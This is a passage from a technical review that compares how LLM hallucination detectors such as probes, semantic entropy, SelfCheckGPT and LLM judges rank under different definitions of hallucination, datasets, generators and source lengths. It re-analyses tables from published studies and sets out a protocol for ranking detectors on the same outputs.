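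Detection rates within the group of seven also vary widely around their averages, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points. Part of that spread may come from thresholds, since a method that flags every answer will detect every error. Comparing individual methods would therefore also require their false alarm rates on correct answers.

The seven methods give expressed uncertainty the highest scores and miss it least often. But when we multiply each class's share of errors by its detection rate, expressed uncertainty makes up only about 2% of the errors they catch under the first scheme and 34% under the second. Semantic illusions make up more than 60% under both. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that hallucination methods mostly measure expressed uncertainty is therefore too strong.

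Another problem with the second scheme is that its labels depend on how the model answers under other instructions, while the methods use only the original question. Nearly all the questions that count as expressed uncertainty under the second scheme were confabulations under the first, meaning the model's original answer was wrong and unhedged. For confabulations and expressed uncertainty together, the methods missed 33.6% under the first scheme and 33.0% under the second. The invitation therefore split one group of answers into an easier part and a smaller, harder part, and the 50.4% describes only the harder part.

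The results do support the claim that these methods work better on questions where the model expresses doubt if the prompt invites it. An uncertainty measure should behave this way, and the behavior is useful for catching wrong answers.

### Errors that a generator repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, come closer to the ideal test because they give a score for every detector. They asked four generators questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, and drew 15 extra answers to each question. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 extra answers had the same meaning as the original, and inconsistent otherwise. They tested each detector on two sets, one for each kind of error. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of correct ones.

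The table shows their AUROCs averaged over the eight combinations of generator and dataset. P(True) scores an answer by the probability the generator assigns to "True" when prompted about whether its own answer is correct.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Rank | Self-consistent errors | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.909 | 1 | 0.807 | 1 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 2 | 0.749 | 2 |
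| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 3 | 0.463 | 5 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 4 | 0.665 | 3 |
| Token probability | 0.754 | 5 | 0.563 | 4 |

Spearman's rho between these two rankings is 0.7. In the eight individual combinations it ranges from −0.4 to 0.9, with a mean of 0.46. A probe ranks first on self-consistent errors in all eight and on inconsistent errors in seven, so a reader who can train a probe would usually choose one for either kind of error. The kind of error matters much more when choosing among the three detectors that need no training. Of these three, semantic entropy ranks first on inconsistent errors in all eight combinations, but on self-consistent errors it never ranks first and ranks last in six.

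The test's design nearly guarantees that reversal. When all the samples have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero, so a self-consistent error can never score higher than a correct answer. The AUROC could rise above 0.5 only if the entropy were computed from new samples. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) avoids this circularity by using separate information to define the groups and to test detection, and it still finds that repeated errors are harder to detect. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the detectors that don't compare samples also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors, with drops of 0.15 to 0.23 for token probability and 0.09 to 0.15 for P(True).

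Based on the averages in the table, P(True) would outperform semantic entropy if more than about a third of errors were self-consistent. Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors make up a larger share of their total. A ranking made with a small generator will therefore tend to favour semantic entropy more than one made with a large generator.

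*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divided errors by blocking the generator's attention to the subject of a question and measuring how far its predictions shifted, without drawing samples. A large shift suggests that the answer came from a learned association, as when a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together. With LLaMA-3-8B, detectors had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the rest.

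Only 16% of that model's errors were of the harder kind, so an overall score would largely hide the weakness. The share was about 29% for the subjects with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and 1% for the least-viewed. A test built from obscure questions can therefore make a detector look better than it will be on the topics people usually ask about. However, Cheang and colleagues set the dividing line at the average shift for correct answers, so the harder errors resemble correct answers partly by selection. This puts detectors that use internal states at a disadvantage.

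Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) divide errors in a similar way in *When the Wrong Key Wins*. They therefore recommend uncertainty methods for unstable answers and outside evidence for false information that the model has learned.

### Geometric statistics and scores far below chance

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, included defects that have little to do with truth. They tested three statistics computed from the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. For a text of $m$ tokens, let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ be the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between the tokens' hidden representations. The hidden score and the matrix entropy are

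$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_{i=1}^{m}q_i\log q_i,\quad q_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

Both measure how spread out the representations are. The third statistic, the attention score, is the average logarithm of the attention weight from each token to itself.

The responses follow a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Other questions ask for the year of a historical event or the number of times a word occurs in a list. Yeats and colleagues altered correct responses in five ways and had the model read them. These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each alteration, with the three subjects combined:

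| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| "Probably" or "maybe" before the answer | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Response to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Answer repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Of the three detectors, the attention score is best at detecting wrong numbers and matrix entropy is worst. But on incoherent responses, which repeat the answer with conflicting numbers, matrix entropy is nearly perfect, while the attention and hidden scores fail. The hidden score's AUROC of 0.03 means that it separates incoherent responses from correct ones almost perfectly but ranks the incoherent ones as safer. Reversing its sign would fix this but ruin its performance on irrelevant and unfinished responses.

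Length and repetition probably explain much of this pattern. Repeating a sentence produces many similar representations, which pushes some eigenvalues towards zero and lowers the hidden score. Matrix entropy can be as high as $\log m$, so it tends to rise with length. This would explain why matrix entropy does best on the longest responses and falls below chance on the shortest. The statistics may not detect incoherence itself. Repeating the test with responses of equal length would help settle this.

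The detector also varies somewhat within the table, because each figure comes from whichever of the model's 32 layers gave the highest AUROC. The attention score, for example, uses layer 30 for wrong numbers and layer 5 for irrelevant responses. Choosing the best layer inflates the high values, but the low ones are more convincing because no layer scored above 0.03.

Only the first alteration creates a factual error. "The answer is probably 2438" is true, and so is a correct reply to the wrong question. If a benchmark put all five kinds in one "hallucinated" class, its ranking would mostly reflect how the statistics change with irrelevance, repetition and missing text.

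The combined figures are misleading even for wrong numbers. The hidden score's AUROC was 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting, but only 0.57 overall, because the score's usual level differs between subjects. Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each response with copies whose answers they had changed by 1, 2 or 5. On the smallest numerical errors, this raised the combined AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The correction is easy to apply to a template with a numerical answer, but for ordinary text someone would first have to locate the answer and find suitable alternatives.

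### True and false additions in FHSumBench

Unlike these studies, the FHSumBench benchmark tests the difference between unfaithfulness and factual error. Qi, Cao and colleagues present it in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025). They took correct news summaries and inserted a short description after a name. If the source mentions Belfast without describing it, "a city of the United Kingdom" is a true addition and "a city in America" is a false one. The set has 501 summaries with a true addition, 410 with a false one and 425 with neither.

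Each evaluator must decide whether a summary is faithful to the article and whether it is factual. A summary that adds true information not found in the article should be labeled "unfaithful but factual", and one that adds false information should be labeled both unfaithful and not factual. Some evaluators also retrieve background knowledge, and two versions split the summary into claims and check each one. The bottom two rows pair a tool that checks faithfulness (AlignScore or WeCheck) with one that checks facts (FacTool or the automatic version of FActScore). The figures show the share of summaries classified correctly, and guessing would get about a third right.

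| Evaluator | True addition | False addition | No addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, plain prompt | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, three examples | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, background knowledge | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
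| Qwen2.5-72B, claims checked against article and knowledge together | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, claims checked against article first | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| AlignScore with FacTool | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| WeCheck with FActScore | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Every evaluator does better on false additions than on true ones. For the six versions of Qwen2.5-72B, rho between the two columns is −0.83, so the versions that are best at recognizing true additions tend to be worst at recognizing false ones. This is partly a trade-off between the classes, since the two claim-by-claim versions recognize more true additions but misclassify about half of the summaries that have no addition.

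These figures don't quite give a ranking under each definition, because they combine two kinds of mistake. An evaluator that labels a true addition as false has still detected that the summary is unfaithful, while one that labels the summary faithful has missed the problem. Qi and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning and found that it had labeled the summary faithful in 63% of them. At that rate, GPT-4o accepted about half of the true additions as faithful.

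In one of these mistakes, a summary describes Scotland as "home nation of the United Kingdom", which the article doesn't mention. GPT-4o classed the phrase as factual but irrelevant in its reasoning, then judged the summary faithful. A judge may accept a statement it identifies as true even when prompted to check only against the source. Such a judge will score higher under factual-error labels than under unfaithfulness labels.

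The paper's headline scores look too low. GPT-4o's accuracies on the three classes under the plain prompt average 0.62, but the published recall is 0.465, exactly three quarters of that. The published figure apparently also averages in a fourth class, faithful but false, which contains no summaries.

### How far constructed errors stand in for natural ones

The altered responses in the geometric study and the additions in FHSumBench are constructed errors. They are easier to obtain than natural errors, and as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out, researchers know exactly where each one is. Natural errors can also be scarce. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark on scientific peer review, two experts read 1,161 real reviews and found 20 hallucinations. With so few hallucinations, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92.

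Natural errors can nevertheless give a different ranking. Qi and colleagues ran the same evaluators on the summaries by Maynez and colleagues, where language models had made the errors themselves. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Version | True additions: constructed, natural | False additions: constructed, natural |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.41, 0.54 | 0.79, 0.73 |
| Three examples | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.90, 0.83 |
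| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.26, 0.35 | 0.88, 0.82 |
| Background knowledge | 0.32, 0.59 | 0.92, 0.83 |
| Claims checked against article and knowledge together | 0.50, 0.06 | 0.79, 0.86 |
| Claims checked against article first | 0.47, 0.08 | 0.81, 0.88 |

The two versions that lead on constructed true additions come last on natural ones. Rho between constructed and natural errors is −0.6 for true additions and 0.09 for false ones. With six versions, a rho of −0.6 or lower would occur by chance about one time in eight, and the natural set has only about 70 true additions. But a fall from 0.50 to 0.06 is too large to be noise. The cause may be the rule that one claim judged false makes the whole summary false, since a naturally flawed summary has more claims that the evaluator might judge false.

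The form of the insertion also matters. Every addition in FHSumBench is a short description after a name, and Qi and colleagues warn that a detector could learn this pattern. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of financial question answering, tested a detector that was comparatively good at catching small edits and poor at catching answers that were far from the truth. The detector also caught unsupported claims relatively easily when they followed an otherwise intact answer.

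*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that the score of a probe called DRIFT on HaluEval fell from 0.96 on the dataset's ready-made answers to 0.62 when the model wrote its own. However, the prompts in the ready-made version contained both the right and the wrong answer, and a simple measure of word similarity, with no access to the model, scored 0.98. The drop therefore reflects this flawed format as well as any difference between constructed and natural errors.

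With constructed errors, a researcher can change one property at a time to find out what a detector responds to. These tests can show that a judge overlooks true additions or that a statistic rises with length. But they are a poor basis for choosing a detector unless the detectors rank similarly on a sample of natural errors.

### Ranking the same outputs under several definitions

A team with its own generator can run the full comparison on natural outputs:

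1. Collect outputs from ordinary use, with the prompts and any source documents. If some kinds of error are rare, add more of them and weight the results back to their normal frequency.
2. Have annotators record facts about each claim instead of a verdict. They should note whether the source supports it, whether dated reference works confirm or refute it, whether the things it names exist, and whether it is hedged. Two people should label at least part of the set independently.
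3. Derive every set of labels from these records by a written rule. One rule might count any unsupported claim, another any false claim, and a third any false claim without a hedge. Separate annotation rounds for each definition would mix changes in definition with differences between annotators.
4. Run each detector once and save its scores. If an LLM judge gets a different prompt for each definition, enter each prompt as a separate detector and score it under all the definitions.
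5. Compute an AUROC for each detector under each definition, along with rho between the rankings. Also report how often each type of output outscores each other type, for example how often false claims outscore true but unsupported ones. Readers can then recompute the ranking for their own mix of outputs.
6. Estimate the uncertainty with the paired bootstrap, recomputing rho on each draw as well as the gap between the leading detectors under each definition.
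7. Compute rho between the rankings from two annotators who applied the same definition. If it is no higher than rho between two definitions, the change in order may come from labelling differences instead of the definitions.

The result fits in a small table. The numbers here are invented:

| Detector | Factual error | Unfaithful | False and unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without the source | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
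| Probe | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Entailment model with the source | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Rho with the factual-error ranking (95% interval) | 1 | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.2) | 0.8 (0.4 to 1) |

In this example, the entailment model is the best choice for checking summaries, although it ranks last for factual errors. Ignoring hedged errors changes the order only at the bottom, so the judge remains the first choice. When the top two detectors are nearly tied, rho can vary a lot between draws without practical consequence, so the interval for the gap between the two detectors is a better guide to whether the choice matters.

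## Comparing rankings across datasets

Few readers can run their own test, so most will compare published rankings from different datasets. Many things besides the definition of hallucination can affect these rankings, including the generator, the length of the sources, the share of hallucinated outputs, the origin of the errors and the detector's training data. Comparing datasets that share a definition shows how much these other factors change the ranking.

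### Seventeen datasets under one label rule

Li and colleagues offer the widest comparison, with 17 datasets. Their question-answering column averages results over eight datasets, and their retrieval column covers only the RAGTruth prompts. The table below shows eight of their 17 entries, with ranks in brackets. SEP is a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, and self-evaluation asks the generator whether its own answer is correct.

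| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3-8B, questions | Qwen3-8B, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.820 (1) | 0.802 (1) | 0.737 (4) | 0.603 (9) |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 (2) | 0.780 (2) | 0.809 (1) | 0.734 (2) |
| SEP | 0.810 (3) | 0.745 (3) | 0.648 (6) | 0.592 (10) |
| MIND | 0.775 (4) | 0.652 (10) | 0.754 (3) | 0.792 (1) |
| Perplexity | 0.760 (5) | 0.708 (6) | 0.666 (5) | 0.690 (4) |
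| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.737 (6) | 0.713 (5) | 0.626 (8) | 0.679 (5) |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 (8) | 0.730 (4) | 0.769 (2) | 0.567 (13) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 (13) | 0.513 (17) | 0.590 (16) | 0.612 (8) |

For Llama, the top three are the same in both columns. The squared rank differences over all 17 entries add up to 124, so Spearman's rho is $1-6\cdot 124/(17\cdot 288)$, or 0.85. For Qwen, the squared differences add up to 392, and rho is 0.52.

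Self-evaluation on Qwen3-8B falls the most, from second place to thirteenth. Its high rank on questions is partly due to HotpotQA, where its AUROC is 0.969. Every AUROC for Qwen3-8B on that dataset is a multiple of 1/128, which would happen if the test contained only 64 pairs of a hallucinated and a correct answer (from eight hallucinated and eight correct answers, for instance) and ties counted as half. Without HotpotQA, self-evaluation ranks fourth on questions, so it still falls a long way. On the larger Qwen3-14B, it falls from third to fourteenth.

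The definition of hallucination in the self-evaluation prompt can't be the only cause of its change in rank. The prompt is about whether an answer is true, not whether the passages support it, so it should do worse on a retrieval task, but on Llama it rises from eighth to fourth.

The question-answering column is also a poor stand-in for factual error, because four of its eight datasets supply a text to answer from. The per-dataset results allow a cleaner comparison. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA test what the model knows, while RAGTruth and XSum, a set of news articles to summarize, supply a source. These are the values of rho over the 17 entries:

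| Datasets compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and RAGTruth | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA and XSum | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA and RAGTruth | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA and XSum | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| RAGTruth and XSum (both with a source) | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| TriviaQA and TruthfulQA (both without) | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Detector rankings agree no better between datasets with the same type of task than between datasets with different types. For Llama, agreement averages 0.74 for both the two same-task pairs and the four mixed pairs. For Qwen, the same-task pairs agree less than the mixed pairs. Some of this is noise, since TruthfulQA and XSum have small test sets. On Llama-3.2-3B, they contain 154 and 200 answers, and the 95% intervals are mostly 0.14 to 0.18 wide.

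The table can't settle how much the definition of hallucination matters, because Li and colleagues use nearly the same labeling rule throughout, so it compares kinds of task more than definitions. RAGTruth's expert labels are for other models' answers, so Li and colleagues use their usual judge to label the new ones. The judge is given the source but isn't told that every claim must be supported by it.

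### Changing only the generator, or only the code

In the same results, the ranking can also change when only the generator changes. On RAGTruth, rho between the rankings for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B is 0.31. It is 0.91 between the two Qwen models but 0.25 between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, so models from the same family don't reliably give the same order. With Llama-3.1-8B, switching from RAGTruth to TriviaQA changes the ranking much less than keeping RAGTruth and switching to Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.2-3B.

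A detector's code can also affect its ranking. *The Illusion of Progress* and Li and colleagues both tested detectors on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and both used GPT-4o-mini to compare answers with references. Semantic entropy ranked first in *The Illusion of Progress* but fourteenth in Li and colleagues' study, where its AUROC was 0.709, against 0.910 for perplexity. Li and colleagues drew five samples and used an older entailment model because the usual one didn't run in their software. They also dropped refusals, which the earlier study counted as hallucinated. Any of these choices could have contributed to the difference in rank, though none of them changes what counts as a wrong answer.

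Li and colleagues also use the test labels to choose the direction of each detector's score, and none of their reported AUROCs is below 0.5. Under this rule, the AUROC of 0.285 that Ansari and Agrahari measured for perplexity in one experiment would appear as 0.715. The rule inflates the AUROCs of weaker detectors and hides any detector whose score points in opposite directions on different datasets. A user without labels can't know which way to read such a score.

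Some of the figures are also doubtful. HaloScope, a classifier fitted to hidden states, has the same AUROC, to two decimals of a percentage point, for both Llama models on nine datasets. The models wrote different answers, so at least some of those figures must be wrong. For Qwen3-8B, length-normalized entropy and perplexity match on 13 datasets, probably because the code, when it lacks the samples' likelihoods, falls back on a formula that orders answers exactly as perplexity does. These errors don't affect the leading probes, but they make small differences in rho meaningless.

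### Four datasets that all target faithfulness

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* ran six detectors on four datasets where hallucination means content the source doesn't support. The datasets are TRIVIA+, the question-answering parts of HaluEval and RAGTruth, and Dolly, a small set of answers by seven models to 100 questions with web passages. The paper reports F1 scores.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
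|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.870 | 0.342 | 0.664 | 0.614 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
| Plain judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.646 | 0.692 |
| Optimized judge | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.645 | 0.670 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.996 | 0.671 | not tested | 0.663 |

The fine-tuned model ranks first on HaluEval and RAGTruth but fifth of six on TRIVIA+. The two versions of SelfCheckGPT rank highest on Dolly and lowest on RAGTruth. The rankings on HaluEval and TRIVIA+ are nearly reversed (rho = −0.89), although both datasets nominally use the same definition.

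That figure overstates the change. On TRIVIA+, five of the six scores lie within 0.031 of each other, which is less than the margin of error of a single score. Ranked by AUROC instead of F1, the fine-tuned model moves to second place on TRIVIA+ with 0.777, behind SelfCheckGPT with Claude at 0.795. Rho with HaluEval then becomes 0.14.

The difference on RAGTruth is more reliable. SelfCheckGPT with Claude has an AUROC of 0.586 there, compared with 0.825 for the plain judge, a gap too large to be chance. Unusually, SelfCheckGPT's samples in this test come from Claude or GPT-4-mini, while other models wrote the answers. The score therefore measures whether a second model would answer the same way, rather than whether the generator is consistent.

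### The share of hallucinated outputs

F1 depends on prevalence, the share of outputs that are hallucinated. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 18% of RAGTruth's test answers are hallucinated, so flagging everything would score 0.31. On Dolly, where the prevalence is 44.5%, it would score 0.62. SelfCheckGPT's published F1 is about 0.34 on RAGTruth and 0.67 on Dolly, but on both datasets it is only about 0.04 to 0.05 higher than flagging everything.

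The share of answers that are hallucinated can also change the ranking. On TRIVIA+, where that share is about 35%, the few-shot judge catches 84.8% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags about 32% of the sound ones. SelfCheckGPT with Claude catches 72.8% and wrongly flags about 23%. The judge has the higher F1, 0.692 to 0.675. If both kept these rates on a dataset where 18% of answers are hallucinated, SelfCheckGPT would have the higher F1, 0.53 to 0.51, because false alarms lower F1 more when a larger share of answers is sound.

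AUROC doesn't change with the prevalence of hallucinations as long as the two classes otherwise stay the same. SelfCheckGPT's AUROC with Claude falls from 0.906 on HaluEval to 0.586 on RAGTruth, so a difference in prevalence can't explain the drop.

### The length of the source

TRIVIA+ has much longer sources than the other three datasets, averaging 9,300 characters and reaching 94,000. Splitting its test answers by source length changes the order within a single dataset:

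| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000–5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Plain judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Optimized judge | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4-mini | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |

The fine-tuned model drops from second place on the shortest sources to last on the longest, probably because the researchers left the longest 16% of examples out of its training. The plain judge declines least and ranks first on the longest sources. Rho between the first and last columns is −0.09, although both use the same annotators and definition.

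The columns differ in more than source length. Prevalence falls from 40% for short sources to 28% for long ones, which lowers every F1 score, and the questions come from different collections. If the test set has the same mix of lengths as the whole dataset, the last column is based on about 200 answers. The judge's lead of 0.117 over the fine-tuned model is probably real, but the order of the bottom three is not informative.

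Some detectors can't process long sources. ReDeEP, which looks for hallucinations in the attention patterns and internal states of a Llama model, ran out of memory on 14–22% of the TRIVIA+ test answers, even on a graphics card with 95 GB. These answers got a default score of 0.5.

Other detectors read only part of the source. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, ran an entailment model on HaluEval's summaries and gave it the first 800 characters of each document, though the median document has 3,458. The AUROC was 0.567, close to guessing. It rose to 0.629 with 1,600 characters but fell back to 0.577 with 3,200, because the input then exceeded the model's configured length.

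Splitting each document into pieces and checking every sentence of the summary against every piece then raised the AUROC to 0.683, but took about 20 times as many model calls. Much of the original problem was that the model's input had left out the relevant text, so a table with only the first result would misleadingly suggest that entailment models can't check summaries.

### How the errors came about

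HaluEval's induced errors leave traces that a detector can exploit, as one of Faujdar and Kadvani's detectors shows. It uses ROUGE-L to measure word overlap between the answer and the source. On HaluEval, they treat *higher* overlap as a sign of hallucination, although it would normally be a sign of support. This reversed rule has an AUROC of 0.817 on question answering.

Answer length probably explains much of it. Suppose a passage has 50 words. A correct two-word answer that appears in the passage scores $2\cdot 2/52$, or 0.08. A wrong ten-word answer that shares six words with the passage, in the same order, scores $2\cdot 6/60$, or 0.20. The longer answer looks more hallucinated because it has more words that can match the passage. On a dataset where correct answers are long, the same rule could do worse than guessing.

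Even within HaluEval, the ranking of detectors changes with the task. On question answering, BERTScore, which measures similarity using word embeddings, is the best single detector at 0.821, and the entailment model is third at 0.795. On dialogue, the entailment model is best at 0.713, compared with 0.637 for BERTScore. ChatGPT wrote the induced errors in both parts, so differences in the generator or the origin of the errors don't explain this change.

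*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared HaluEval with Begin, a collection of dialogue replies that people labelled for faithfulness to a supplied text. Critic is a classifier trained on dialogue to find unfaithful replies. $Q^2$ generates questions from a reply and checks the answers against the source. K-BertScore measures how similar the reply is to the source.

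| Detector | Metric | Begin (three parts) | HaluEval, dialogue | HaluEval, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | Weighted F1 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| LLM judge | Weighted F1 | 0.71–0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| $Q^2$ | PRAUC | 0.56–0.76 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| K-BertScore | PRAUC | 0.43–0.70 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

The published table mixes two metrics. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, weighted by class size, while PRAUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector that scores at random has a PRAUC equal to the share of positive cases, so the same PRAUC can be good on one dataset and bad on another. Only rows with the same metric are comparable, so the four rows can't be combined into a single ranking.

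Within each metric, the leading detector still changes from one dataset to another. Critic beats the judge on two of Begin's three parts but clearly loses to it on both parts of HaluEval. $Q^2$ beats K-BertScore on all of Begin but trails it on HaluEval, though by only 0.01 on questions.

Critic's score of 0.49 on the dialogue part of HaluEval is the most useful figure here. Begin also contains dialogue with a supplied text, so an unfamiliar task can't explain why Critic scores lower on HaluEval. But ChatGPT was told to write the errors in HaluEval, while the replies in Begin come from older models, such as GPT-2 and T5, that were meant to answer correctly, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the instruction.

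The judge does best on average, but its prompt also differs between the two datasets. It is GPT-4o-mini, although the table calls it GPT-4.

### Cues in the training data

A detector can also score well by recognizing which task a response comes from. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that this accounts for much of the performance of several detectors on RAGTruth as a whole. RAGTruth's business descriptions contain far more hallucinations than its answers and summaries, so the paper built a naive classifier that labels every business description as hallucinated and everything else as free of hallucinations.

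Their results for Llama-2-7B imply that 123 of 150 business descriptions in the test set are hallucinated, compared with 52 of 150 answers and 51 of 150 summaries. The naive classifier therefore flags 123 of the 226 hallucinated outputs and 27 of the 224 sound ones. A yes-or-no score that flags a share $t$ of the hallucinated outputs and a share $f$ of the sound ones has an AUROC of $(1+t-f)/2$, which gives

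$$\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{123}{226}-\frac{27}{224}\Big)=0.712$$

This matches the published figure. On the same outputs, SAPLMA scores 0.704, SEP scores 0.714, and the two versions of ReDeEP score 0.733 and 0.746. None of them scores much higher than a rule that doesn't depend on what the output claims.

The results for each task confirm the problem. The first version of ReDeEP has an AUROC of 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions, all well below its combined 0.73. The cue is easy to detect because the prompts for business descriptions contain JSON data. A simple probe on Llama's activations recognized those prompts perfectly.

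*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that ReDeEP's AUROC falls from 0.737 on RAGTruth to 0.593 on TRIVIA+, and points to TRIVIA+'s long sources as the reason. But the RAGTruth figure covers all 2,700 test outputs from three tasks, while TRIVIA+ contains only question answering, so much of the fall could come from losing task type as a cue. Li and colleagues publish one RAGTruth figure per detector. If their sample mixes the tasks, the trained probes' high scores could also come from this cue.

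Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514 for a logistic-regression probe and from 0.749 to 0.552 for SAPLMA. ReDeEP, which has tunable settings but no trained classifier, scored 0.516. However, the definition of hallucination changed along with the data. People had labelled RAGTruth for support in the source, while a Llama model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with a reference.

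Testing transfer between tasks within RAGTruth removes that difference. The logistic-regression probe trained on one task had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. But it reached only 0.56 to 0.60 on the task it was trained on, because this comparison used the layer that worked best for all tasks combined. The AUROC therefore had little room to fall, which makes this experiment weaker evidence against transfer than the one with SQuAD.

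### Which detectors hold up

Averaged over all 17 datasets, the results of Li and colleagues are steadier than any single column suggests:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| PRISM | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.689 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.697 | 0.672 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
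| Perplexity | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.696 | 0.679 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.603 | 0.621 | 0.588 | 0.584 |

SAPLMA or MIND comes first for every generator, and the other is never more than 0.03 behind. On seven datasets with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, MIND leads again, averaging 0.796. SAPLMA and MIND are probes fitted separately to each dataset, so the table shows only that they work on many kinds of task when they have suitable labels. The transfer results suggest that a single trained probe wouldn't work everywhere.

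No training-free detector is as steady. Self-evaluation has the best average across the four generators, but its performance collapses on RAGTruth with Qwen, so it is risky for checking answers against documents. Perplexity is nearly as good on average and needs no extra generation. In a timing test on one graphics card, it took 4.5 seconds for up to 100 examples, compared with 174 seconds for self-evaluation and about 440 for SelfCheckGPT.

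LLM judges perform most consistently across datasets at detecting unfaithfulness to a source. On the three datasets with natural errors in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, the few-shot judge is always within 0.043 of the best F1, and the plain judge within 0.054. SelfCheckGPT with Claude is 0.325 below the best F1 on RAGTruth. The judges fall far behind the fine-tuned model only on HaluEval, where that model's advantage probably comes from artifacts in the data.

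These tables don't show whether a good judge beats a good probe, because neither paper tested the full set of methods. Li and colleagues didn't test a separate LLM judge or an entailment model that reads the source, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* didn't test SAPLMA, MIND or PRISM.

None of the comparisons in this section uses a 2026 frontier model as the generator. Most use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial models date from 2024 or earlier. The ranking may well differ for current systems. Stronger generators tend to make fewer errors, and a lower prevalence of hallucinations favours detectors with few false alarms. In TRIVIA+, 18% of the commercial model's answers were hallucinated, compared with 43% of those from the open model Mixtral, even though the researchers had picked questions on which the commercial model's answers looked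 wrong.

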